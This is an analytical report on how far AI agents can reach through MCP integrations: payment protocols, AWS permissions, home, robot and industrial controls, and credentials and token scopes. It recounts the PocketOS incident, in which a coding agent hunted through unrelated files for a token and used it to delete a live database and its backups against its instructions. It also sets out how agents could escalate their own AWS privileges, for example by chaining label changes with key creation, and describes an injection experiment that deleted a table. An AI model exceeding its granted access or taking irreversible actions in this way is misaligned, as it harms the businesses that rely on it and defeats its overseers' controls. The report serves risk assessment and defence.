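The x402 protocol, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets software buy small online services. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, describes how each purchase works. The agent requests something, such as a page of data, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain.

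No person approves the payment, and Hodge points out that this sequence has no place for a confirmation step or a review. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) compares the usual arrangement to an allowance, in which a developer puts money in the agent's wallet and the agent spends it as it works. The balance is the main limit, along with any rules the developer builds into the software that signs payments. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo have a rival system, the Machine Payments Protocol. According to Dune's *Market Data Feeds*, it lets an agent authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many tiny payments within that limit.

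Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists Visa Intelligent Commerce and the Trusted Agent Protocol among schemes that extend card authorisation and fraud checks to purchases that an agent starts, but it doesn't give their spending limits. An example in the documentation of Basis Theory, a payments software company, allows an agent to buy $100 of office supplies from one shop over a card network, with permission expiring in July 2030. The amount is modest, but an attacker would have years to spend it, compared with an hour in AP2's example.

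| Scheme | Limit on each payment | Limit on payees | Expiry | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Optional | Optional list | Optional, short one recommended | Optional budget |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Required | One merchant | Required | None across tokens |
| x402, as Hodge and Grigera Naón describe it | The price the agent agrees to | None in the basic exchange | None on the allowance | The wallet's balance and any top-ups |
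| Basis Theory's example | $100 allowance | One merchant | July 2030 | $100 allowance |

None of these limits appears in an MCP server's public listing, so a server that pays through Stripe is at level 3 whether the user has authorised $5 or $5,000.

### How much money do agents move?

The best published figures cover x402, because anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain. Grigera Naón reports a Chainalysis analysis that counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base up to mid-2025 and over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

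Wallets have also become more active. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Because top-ups are so common, an agent can usually spend more over a month than its wallet currently holds.

However, a large number of x402 payments doesn't necessarily mean many purchases by agents. Any script can use the protocol, and a scheduled program leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge tried to separate the two, starting with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers left $25.6 million of likely commerce.

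Hodge then applied two tests to identify which payers were agents. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the likely commerce under these tests (about $150,000 to $1.9 million).

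| What the figure covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x402 on Base, to the third quarter of 2026 (Grigera Naón) | Over 138 million | Not given |
| x402 on three blockchains, from May 2025 (Hodge) | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Likely commerce within that total (Hodge) | Not given | $25.6 million |
| Likely agents within that commerce (Hodge) | Not given | $0.15–1.9 million |
| x402 without identified test and sham payments, to April 2026 (Visa) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
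| Machine Payments Protocol, first few weeks (Visa) | About 115,000 | About $25,000 |

Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price. The tests also exclude any payer whose payments average a dollar or more, so they can't detect an agent that makes a few large transfers. This is a serious gap in assessing consequences, because those agents could do the most damage with a single mistake. The estimate is good evidence that agents' small purchases on x402 add up to little, but it doesn't cover all the money agents move.

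Visa describes the average payment on both protocols as "a fraction of a cent", but its totals give averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for the Machine Payments Protocol. The typical payment may be less than a cent, with a few larger ones raising the average.

None of these figures include ordinary shopping. Visa distinguishes tiny payments between programs from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, which mostly go through card networks. At Hodge's overall average of 26 cents per x402 payment, one $300 flight is worth more than 1,100 payments. A modest number of agents booking travel could therefore move more money than all the visible x402 payments combined, but there is no comparable public record of card purchases.

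### Regulators turn to agents that pay

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has paid particular attention to agents that can move money. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules as agents spread in banking. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) described plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions.

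The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in late November, with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the main concern is agents that move from giving information to initiating transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they gain new functions.

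The FCA's distinction between informing and transacting is similar to Stein's distinction between level 1 and the levels above it. But the FCA's distinction also covers borrowing and investing, which don't clearly fit on a scale of payments. For example, an agent that takes out a £10,000 loan brings money in but leaves its user with a debt.

Nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Visa says it could be the user, the platform running the agent, the model's developer or the merchant, and points out that chargeback rules assume purchases happen at human speed and usually involve one clear order. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a UK security think tank, raises the same question about an agent that a fraudster tricks into paying.

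Missing evidence is part of the difficulty. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2's signed mandates and receipts could supply that record, but the protocol leaves others to decide how to use them in a dispute.

Reimbursement changes who bears a loss, but not how large it is. If an agent makes a mistaken £5,000 payment and the bank reimburses the customer, the customer loses nothing and the bank may lose £5,000. The agent would seem harmless if it were weighted only by the customer's losses, so it is better to count the whole loss and record separately who would bear it.

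## Which integrations reach servers, networks and physical machines?

Unlike a payment, a command to a server or a machine doesn't come with an amount. An agent that shuts down the wrong server can interrupt every business that depends on it, and one that opens the wrong valve can injure someone. Some server and network permissions also let an agent give itself more permissions.

### One tool, 15,000 operations

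Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers, storage, databases and networks, and its customers can create, change or delete nearly all of these through software. Its official MCP server lets an agent search AWS's documentation without logging in. AWS says the agent can also run Python scripts in a sandbox and send commands to AWS's services if it has the user's credentials.

A single tool, `aws___call_aws`, can carry out any AWS API operation. mcp.directory's *AWS MCP Server Setup Guide (2026)* (2026), a third-party guide, puts the number of operations at over 15,000. All of them count as one tool in a tally of tools. If AWS had published each operation as a separate tool, this server would have about a twelfth as many tools as Stein found in total.

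The agent's capabilities with that tool depend on the permissions of the user who connects it. The server uses the user's own credentials, and according to AWS the agent needs the same permissions the user would need to make the request directly. An administrator's agent can therefore delete the company's servers, while the agent of an employee who can only view usage reports can do little more than fetch them.

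An owner can also set stricter rules for agents than for people. AWS lets a company block some or all actions requested through the MCP server while still allowing employees to perform them directly. In one of AWS's examples, agents can read files in S3, AWS's storage service, but can't delete them.

Amazon has a separate server, with much coarser permissions, for EKS, its service for deploying software on groups of machines called clusters. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* lists one permission for read-only tools and another for "privileged" tools. Neither can be limited to a particular cluster, so an owner who wants to confine an agent to a test cluster has to use other controls.

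### AWS's five levels of access

AWS assigns an access level to each action in its services. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five:

| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing that something exists, but not its contents | Listing the files in a storage "bucket" |
| Read | Viewing contents and settings | Opening one of those files |
| Tagging | Changing only the labels on something | Labelling a role, which is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on |
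| Write | Creating, changing or deleting things | Adding a file, or deleting the bucket |
| Permissions management | Changing who has access | Rewriting the bucket's access rules |

This is a good working scale for weighting infrastructure tools. The company that runs the service assigns the levels, so nobody has to guess them from a tool's description, and the scale separates changing data from changing access. Its main weakness is the Write level, which covers both adding a file and deleting everything in storage. An analyst would still need to grade those actions by reversibility.

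AWS's summaries of a user's permissions also need careful reading. They mark an access level as "Full" if the user has every action in it and "Limited" if the user has some but not all. Even one permitted action under "Limited: Permissions management" could be enough to obtain all the others.

### Permission to grant permissions

Suppose an agent can view 300 kinds of records in a company's AWS account and can also perform `AttachUserPolicy`, which attaches a set of permissions to a user. If nothing restricts that action, the agent can give itself full administrator permissions over the whole AWS account. Removing `AttachUserPolicy` would therefore change what the agent can do far more than adding another 300 viewing permissions.

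A measure of reach should therefore start with the permissions an agent has and add whatever it could use them to obtain:

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ G(Pₙ)

Here P₀ is the set of permissions the owner granted, and G(Pₙ) is the set that an agent with permissions Pₙ could give itself. The calculation stops when a step adds nothing new. If an agent can only view records, the calculation usually stops at once. If an agent can join a group whose members can create keys for any user, it joins the group in the first step and obtains an administrator's key in the second.

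An action's name isn't enough to calculate G. AWS lets owners restrict which permissions `AttachUserPolicy` can attach and put a "permissions boundary" on an account, which caps what the account can do. If the action can attach only permissions to view invoices, it adds almost nothing to the agent's reach.

AWS's levels don't identify all the actions that matter here. AWS says that most actions in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that controls users and their permissions, are at the Permissions management level. But in the current list of IAM operations from AWS, only 24 of about 170 have that label. Several others can enlarge an agent's reach just as much:

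| Action | AWS's level | How it could enlarge an agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateAccessKey` | Write | Creates a key for another user, such as an administrator |
| `CreateLoginProfile` | Write | Sets a password for another user |
| `AddUserToGroup` | Write | Gives an account all the permissions of a group |
| `PassRole` | Write | Gives a role to a rented server, which the agent may control |
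| `TagUser` | Tagging, Write | Changes a label that an access rule depends on |

The last row is easy to miss. AWS lets an owner write rules that depend on labels, such as one that allows an agent to create keys only for users labelled "test". If the agent can also change labels, it can label an administrator "test" and then create a key for that administrator. In this example, neither permission is dangerous without the other.

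Creating a key can also let an agent bypass the special rules for agents. If the agent can run code outside AWS, it could use its new key to contact AWS directly. A rule that blocks actions arriving through the MCP server would not apply to those requests.

The best way to weight integrations is to start with AWS's levels and raise to the top level every action that creates credentials, changes memberships or could satisfy an access rule. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor permissions management, and the same advice makes sense for these actions.

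AWS also publishes an MCP server that customers run on their own machines. As of August 2025, it had a read-only setting, off by default, that used the labels to block every operation marked Write. An operation labelled only "Permissions management" would have passed this filter, so an agent in read-only mode could have changed access rules. The current IAM list avoids this problem by giving those operations both labels. AWS calls IAM permissions the primary control, which is sensible because they apply whether or not the setting is on.

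Network access needs its own entry. AWS's top level excludes controls such as security groups, which determine what traffic can reach a server. An agent that opens a private database to the internet gains no new permissions, but it gives strangers a route to the data. The calculation above would leave this out because it covers only what the agent can obtain.

### Homes

Home automation is the easiest kind of physical control to set up. Home Assistant, a program for running household devices, has an official MCP integration that groups its tools into sets. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* says that one set, "Device control", can see and operate only the devices the owner has exposed. Another set can read all devices, logs and history and "perform any action". All sets are on by default. An owner who wants to keep an agent from controlling the front door lock would therefore have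 to leave the lock unexposed and also turn off the broader set.

A similar program, openHAB, lets people ask an agent to dim the office lights or to report if the garage door opens. They can also ask it to turn on a porch light every day at sunset, which sets up a schedule, so one conversation can lead to hundreds of later actions. The software uses approximate matching to work out which device the user means. This is convenient, but a wrong match could matter more for a heater than for a light.

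The tools are the same whatever devices the owner connects. A tool that might unlock a door in one home would probably cause a nuisance at worst in a home with only smart lamps.

Some limits are built into the device. A heater with a thermal cut-out switches off when it gets too hot, whether a person or an agent turned it on. The cut-out still works if an attacker has taken over the agent, so it should reduce the integration's weight more than a written instruction to be careful would.

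### Robots, drones and laboratory arms

What an agent can do with a robot depends on the kind of command the robot accepts. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control simulated and real robots. These ranged from setting the force of each motor to sending simple instructions to a pretrained controller, a separate program that turned them into coordinated movements.

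Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models could send only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model generated its next command. When a pretrained controller kept a four-legged robot upright, the model only had to set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

The controller is therefore a natural place for limits. If it caps walking speed, a model sending commands through it cannot make the robot run. Similarly, a model cannot send a drone into closed airspace if the drone's own software refuses to enter it. Drone navigation is one of the high-stakes uses for which Stein found a published server. An integration that gives direct access to the motors bypasses these limits and should have a higher weight, even if current models are too slow to make much use of it.

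A robotic arm on a fixed base doesn't need to balance, so slow commands are less of a problem. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible to use language models to control such arms in laboratory automation and light manufacturing. The fixed base limits what the arm can touch, but in a laboratory that might include acids and glassware.

In that study, published in July 2026, the best model completed only 5.5% of its tasks when directing a simulated arm without a pretrained controller. Later models are far more capable. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five attempts, the model had made a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

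The robotics company XDOF has tested models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated 29-joint humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored perfectly at fitting parts onto a cart. But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in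 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

General-purpose models now hold the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of systems designed for the job, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground also found that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes in at least four out of five attempts grew from a quarter to 43% in three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

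A robot's integration can stay the same while the agent using it becomes much more capable, so a weight based on what models could do in July would already be too low. It is safer to base the weight on what the robot could do under competent control, and to record the model's ability separately.

Success rates are also a poor measure of danger. A robot that can walk across a room but can't load a dishwasher can still knock someone over, and it may break things when it fails. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that delays and unreliability matter most where safety is at stake, though its author expects that both problems can be overcome.

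### Factories, power and water

Industrial controllers run machinery such as pumps, turbines and dams. They belong to what engineers call operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses a standard model of an industrial site, which runs from the machinery up to the office:

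| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move things | Supplying data |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or production line | Small predictive models, for example to spot faults |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment problems |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

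These levels suggest weighting an industrial integration by the lowest level at which it can change something. An agent that can rewrite a level 1 controller's program can change what a pump does, while an agent that studies last month's pump readings on an office computer can't start the pump if data travels only from the plant to the office.

CISA recommends a one-way arrangement, in which the site sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the site's control network. It advises operators to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Sites should also be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because the models can give false information.

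Read-only access can also cause harm here. CISA warns that an AI system can raise false alarms, which distract operators and cause needless shutdowns, or give operators wrong information that leads to unsafe conditions. This harm comes through a person who trusts the system's output. Read-only access should get some weight, but less than direct control, because an operator can check the output against another instrument.

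The guidance dates from a year before the latest robot results, and better models weaken its concern about reliability. Its case for independent safeguards doesn't depend on that concern, because a safeguard such as a pressure relief valve is useful for working even when the person or program controlling the system has made a mistake.

### A small public record

Very few published servers are built for this kind of work. Stein's breakdown by field includes 59 servers for industrial and agricultural processes, with 664 tools, and 19 for energy and power systems, with 199 tools. The two fields together make up 0.4% of the 17,529 servers in the breakdown. Each received less than 1% of downloads, and Smithery's usage figures round to zero for both.

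These numbers don't measure how many tools control machines, because a server for the energy industry might only report electricity prices. If 36% of these tools can change something, the same share as in Stein's whole collection, that would be about 310 of the 863, and many of those would change documents or databases rather than equipment.

The count also misses physical tools in other fields. Home automation has no obvious place among Stein's 12 fields, and a general browser tool could operate a factory's web-based control panel. Sorting by occupation gives different counts, with 79 servers for production workers and eight for people who install and repair equipment.

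CAISI's category of "physical extensions", such as robotic arms, would be a better basis for a count because it depends on what a tool does. Stein applied this label but didn't report in the paper's text how many tools received it. An analyst with the data could publish that number and then check each tool by hand, since there are probably few enough to do so.

Public counts are a lower bound on how many of these integrations exist. A factory has good reasons not to publish the software that connects an agent to its machines, and its safety may depend partly on keeping that software private. The small numbers are good evidence that few people share such tools openly, but we can infer little from them about how many factories and laboratories use such tools.

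### Its own category, or a high weight?

One argument for treating physical harm as another severe consequence with a high weight is that a separate category for everything that moves or switches on would produce bad rankings. It would rank switching on a lamp, which is trivial, above editing a hospital's allergy list, which changes only data but can kill if an entry is wrong.

That is a good reason not to weight tools by whether they act on physical objects, but it doesn't justify combining injuries with other damage in a single score. Someone would have to decide how many deleted databases equal one broken arm, and users of the score might never see that choice. The safeguards also differ, since a backup can't undo an injury and a request for approval may come too late to stop a moving machine. CISA's vocabulary separates the two kinds of harm, using "safety" only for physical safety and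 "security" for the protection of information.

The better option is a separate entry for possible injury or damage that includes a severity rating. The entry would record what could go wrong, how quickly, and which limits the device itself enforces. A lamp would score close to zero, and a heater with a cut-out would score lower than one without. The allergy list would also get an entry, because any kind of tool that could cause injury would need one.

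To fill in that entry, an analyst has to trace what the agent could reach beyond its own tools. Some industrial sites run their supervisory software on cloud servers. An agent with `AttachUserPolicy` in such a site's cloud account may have no tool that controls a machine, but it could give itself access to the software that operates the pumps.

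## What do the credentials an agent holds really permit?

An agent can do more than its tools allow if its credential grants broader permissions. How much more depends on the kind of credential and on whether the agent can use it directly.

### Keys, tokens and scopes

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, like a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes API keys as giving broad, unscoped access to a service. This warning is fair but too general, since some services offer keys with narrower limits.

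OAuth is a standard for letting a program access an account without giving it the password. The user logs in to the service, sees which permissions the program requests and approves them. The service then issues an access token, which has stated scopes and usually an expiry time. A token with the scope `files:read`, for instance, lets a program open files but not change them. Some services also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

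Most keys and tokens work for anyone who has a copy. NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find and use them.

Under the principle of least privilege, a credential should permit only what the task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. This is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll script takes the same steps every month, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs. An agent told to "sort out this customer's complaint" might need to look up an order, issue a refund or do neither. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Granting the agent every permission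 it might need is easy but leaves it over-privileged most of the time.

### What the tools offer and what the credential allows

Let T be the set of operations that a server's tools can carry out, and C the set that the server's credential allows. An agent that can act only through the server can do what is in both sets:

confined agent: T ∩ C

An agent that can read the credential and send its own requests doesn't need the tools:

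agent with the credential: C

Suppose a shop connects an agent to its order system. The server has three tools, and the credential allows four operations:

| Operation | In T (a tool offers it) | In C (the credential allows it) | Confined agent | Agent with the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Yes | Yes | Can | Can |
| Add a note to an order | Yes | Yes | Can | Can |
| Refund a payment | Yes | No | Can't | Can't |
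| Delete an order | No | Yes | Can't | Can |
| Change prices | No | Yes | Can't | Can |

Someone who read only the server's public listing would worry about refunds, which the order system would reject, and would not know that deletions and price changes were possible. The table also shows that removing deletion from the credential is a stronger safeguard than leaving out a "delete order" tool, since the first protects the shop whether or not the agent is confined and the second only while it is.

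Restricting an agent to its tools makes little difference if one of them accepts any command. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that the official server for Snowflake, a data storage company, has such a tool, `execute_sql`. The tool allows nearly everything the database can do, so the agent can do almost everything its credentials permit.

Coding agents often run unconfined on the user's machine, where they can open files and run commands. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of the standard's access rules, local servers are to take their credentials from the "environment", the settings a program receives when it starts. Those settings may come from a file that the agent can open. Li and colleagues add that local servers usually run with few barriers, so one presented as a document search tool could steal the user's keys for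 logging in to other machines.

An agent with several integrations therefore has this reach, where i runs over its servers and j over the credentials it can read and use:

R = ⋃ᵢ (Tᵢ ∩ Cᵢ) ∪ ⋃ⱼ Cⱼ

The second part can include credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. If one of them lets the agent grant itself permissions or find more credentials, the calculation has to repeat, as it does for cloud accounts.

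Remote servers can prevent much of this by keeping the outside system's credential on the operator's machine. The agent's side then holds only a token for the MCP server. The standard requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids them to pass those tokens to other services. An agent that reads its token can use it only to call the server's tools, so its reach in the outside system is still T ∩ C.

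### GitHub's two ways of narrowing reach

GitHub's MCP server lets users narrow either set. Its read-only mode narrows T by withholding the tools that write. About 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol's blog. Take-up of such options is low because "everyone used the default settings", according to AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a talk by GitHub's Sam Morrow.

The share of agents that can't change anything on GitHub could be higher or lower than 17%. Some of the other 83% may have connected a read-only token, while some of the 17% may have a token with write access on the same machine. Read-only mode doesn't stop an agent from using that token directly.

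Users can narrow C by choosing a token with fewer scopes. Since January 2026, the server has checked the scopes of "classic" access tokens at startup and hidden any tools they don't cover (GitHub, 2026), so the agent sees only T ∩ C. With GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens, the server shows every tool and GitHub rejects calls the token doesn't allow. An agent could therefore appear to have more tools after its owner switched to a more restrictive token.

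### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS provides software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. It hosted its database with Railway, a cloud company. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives an account based largely on posts by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane:

1. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing. It found that its credentials didn't match.
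2. Instead of stopping, the agent searched unrelated files and found a Railway API token.
3. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole Railway account.
4. The agent used the token to send Railway a `volumeDelete` command, which erases a storage volume. The volume held the live database.
5. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion also covered the volume's backups, and it took nine seconds.

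The agent had instructions not to run irreversible commands unless someone asked it to. Those instructions were not part of C, so Railway had no reason to reject the request.

The following morning, rental companies had no record of who was collecting a car or who had paid. PocketOS's staff spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails.

The incident happened on 24 April, though sources disagree about the date. A news article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same article places the incident one day after an announcement on 23 April.

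They also disagree about the damage. That article, written before the recovery, reports that PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text, still lists "significant data loss". Both are out of date. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane confirming the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore about three days of disruption and a weekend of emergency work.

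PocketOS could not have counted on that outcome. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help after deleting a volume through the API on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that API deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applies only to deletions made on Railway's website.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. According to an automated reply from Railway in a later thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, administrators receive an email with a link to restore the volume. These changes make a deletion much easier to undo, but they don't reduce what an account-wide token permits, which includes reading whatever is in the account.

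The remaining dispute is whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane argued that Railway's tokens lacked proper access controls. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace (a team's area) or a single project, and project tokens can apply to just one environment. A token restricted to staging should have kept the agent away from the live database.

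Crane still has a point, because these three types limit where a token works but not which operations it permits. Only Railway's OAuth option, designed for outside apps, has detailed permissions. PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage domains, and none of the three types could be restricted that way.

Railway's official MCP server would not have offered the deletion, because it leaves out destructive actions by design, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Deletion was outside T but inside C, and the agent was not confined. An agent can ignore even Railway's newer remote server if it finds another token, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The more useful change is that the remote server uses short-lived tokens and leaves none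 on the user's disk.

### How servers authenticate

Researchers can't inspect the credentials that most agents hold, but they can see what kinds of login MCP servers use. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 working remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers. Arcade, which sells agent tools, reports figures in *The State of MCP Tools* from Astrix, a security company that examined 5,200 open-source servers.

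| Study | Servers | OAuth | Static key or token | No credential needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 remote | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 internet-facing | 8% | Not separated here | Not separated here |
| Arcade (vendor, from Astrix) | 5,200 open-source | 8.5% | Over half | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues' figures are the best guide to remote servers, because theirs is by far the larger of the two academic samples and they checked it for false positives. The low OAuth share in the vendor figures is less alarming than Arcade suggests, because many open-source servers run locally and, under the MCP standard, local servers should not use its OAuth process.

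The rows also measure different things. An agent's request can involve two credentials, one that lets the client into the MCP server and another that lets the server into the outside system. Zhou and colleagues studied the first, while Arcade's statement that 88% of servers need credentials "to operate" seems to be mainly about the second.

A server with no login can therefore hold a powerful credential, and anyone who connects to it gets T ∩ C without a credential of their own. Zhou and colleagues sampled the servers with no login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

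OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues could fully test only 119 of the 2,428 servers that used it, and all 119 had at least one security flaw. The use of OAuth also doesn't show how many permissions users granted. A token counts as OAuth in these surveys whether its scope is `files:*`, which covers every operation on files, or only `files:read`.

Static keys cause a further problem when a whole organisation shares one. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes companies in which every employee's agent uses the same token. Everyone then has the same C, whatever their job, and every action is logged under one identity.

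### Permissions requested and permissions needed

The best evidence of excess permissions comes from databases. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched two collections totaling 10,862 MCP servers and obtained the code of 254 that connect to SQL databases. They compared the access requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, sorting both into read, write and administration levels.

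For 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level of access than the code needed. Forty-seven called for full control of the database, although 31 of those servers only read or added records. One server's instructions recommended an account with unrestricted access to read three tables of descriptive information. The published files of 46 servers (18.1%) contained working passwords or other login details.

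The 81.5% describes the access developers ask for, but some users will ignore the instructions and create a more limited account. It could also overstate the excess for servers that accept free-form queries, since the code doesn't show which queries users will send. But three levels are too few to detect every kind of excess. If a server needs to read one table but requests read access to all of them, including salaries, Ma and colleagues count it as a match.

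They also showed how an attacker can exploit excess privileges. They set up a supposedly read-only reporting server with an administrator's credential. Malicious text led the agent to issue a command that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command and logged it as an ordinary action by an authorised account.

Their remedy, also called MAP, sets a maximum level for each server program and checks every command before it reaches the database. A program with a "read" limit can't delete a table, even with an administrator's password. In tests, this added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced query throughput by 13.6%. MAP is useful when an owner can't easily replace a broad credential. But it covers only the programs the owner tells it to monitor, so an agent that copied the password into a new program might avoid it.

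### Asking for permissions step by step

Model Context Protocol added a way to request scopes gradually in November 2025, and the July 2026 revision of the standard sets out how it works:

1. The client contacts a server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it requires, such as `files:read`.
2. The user logs in and approves that scope, and the client receives a token.
3. Later, the agent tries to save a file. The server refuses again and names `files:write`.
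4. The client requests a new token that covers both scopes, and tries again once it has one.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can withhold write permission from an agent that never needs it, but authorisation is optional, and a server that uses it doesn't have to name a scope when it first refuses a request. If the server names none, then under the standard, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. MCP's *Security Best Practices* says that list should be short and describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes that mistake and also names no scope in its first refusal, an agent could receive full access at its first login.

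Scopes also accumulate, because each new request includes the earlier ones. If Sₙ is the set of scopes after n approvals and D is what the server now demands, then:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ D

An agent that reads, edits and deletes files during the day may still have all three permissions that evening. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post from a vendor of login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a live database using a scope the user approved three hours earlier. WorkOS says MCP has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm again before such an action. WorkOS has a product to sell, but its example is consistent with the published rules.

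### Shorter and narrower grants

A short expiry time limits how long a forgotten credential is dangerous. If PocketOS's token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. Expiry doesn't limit what an agent can do with a token that is still valid, though, and the deletion took only nine seconds. Refresh tokens also weaken the protection by letting a program keep renewing its access. The Agentic AI Foundation expects them to become more important as agents continue working long after a user's first request.

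Another method ties a token to a secret cryptographic key, so that a copied token doesn't work without the key. NIST recommends this to protect against theft. It should stop someone who finds a token in a log from using it, but it won't stop an agent that can also use the key.

Permissions can be as narrow as a single transaction. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a program specify exactly which action it needs permission for. Instead of a general `payments` scope, an agent could request permission to pay £45 to one supplier, and C would then contain one operation. The signed mandates used for agents' purchases apply the same idea. A related proposal, Transaction Tokens, passes details of the authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that each can receive less authority than the one before.

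Somebody or something has to approve each transaction, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. A hundred narrow permissions that the user approves this way may protect no better than one broad permission. It makes more sense to let software approve routine transactions within fixed limits and to ask a person about the few that could do serious harm.

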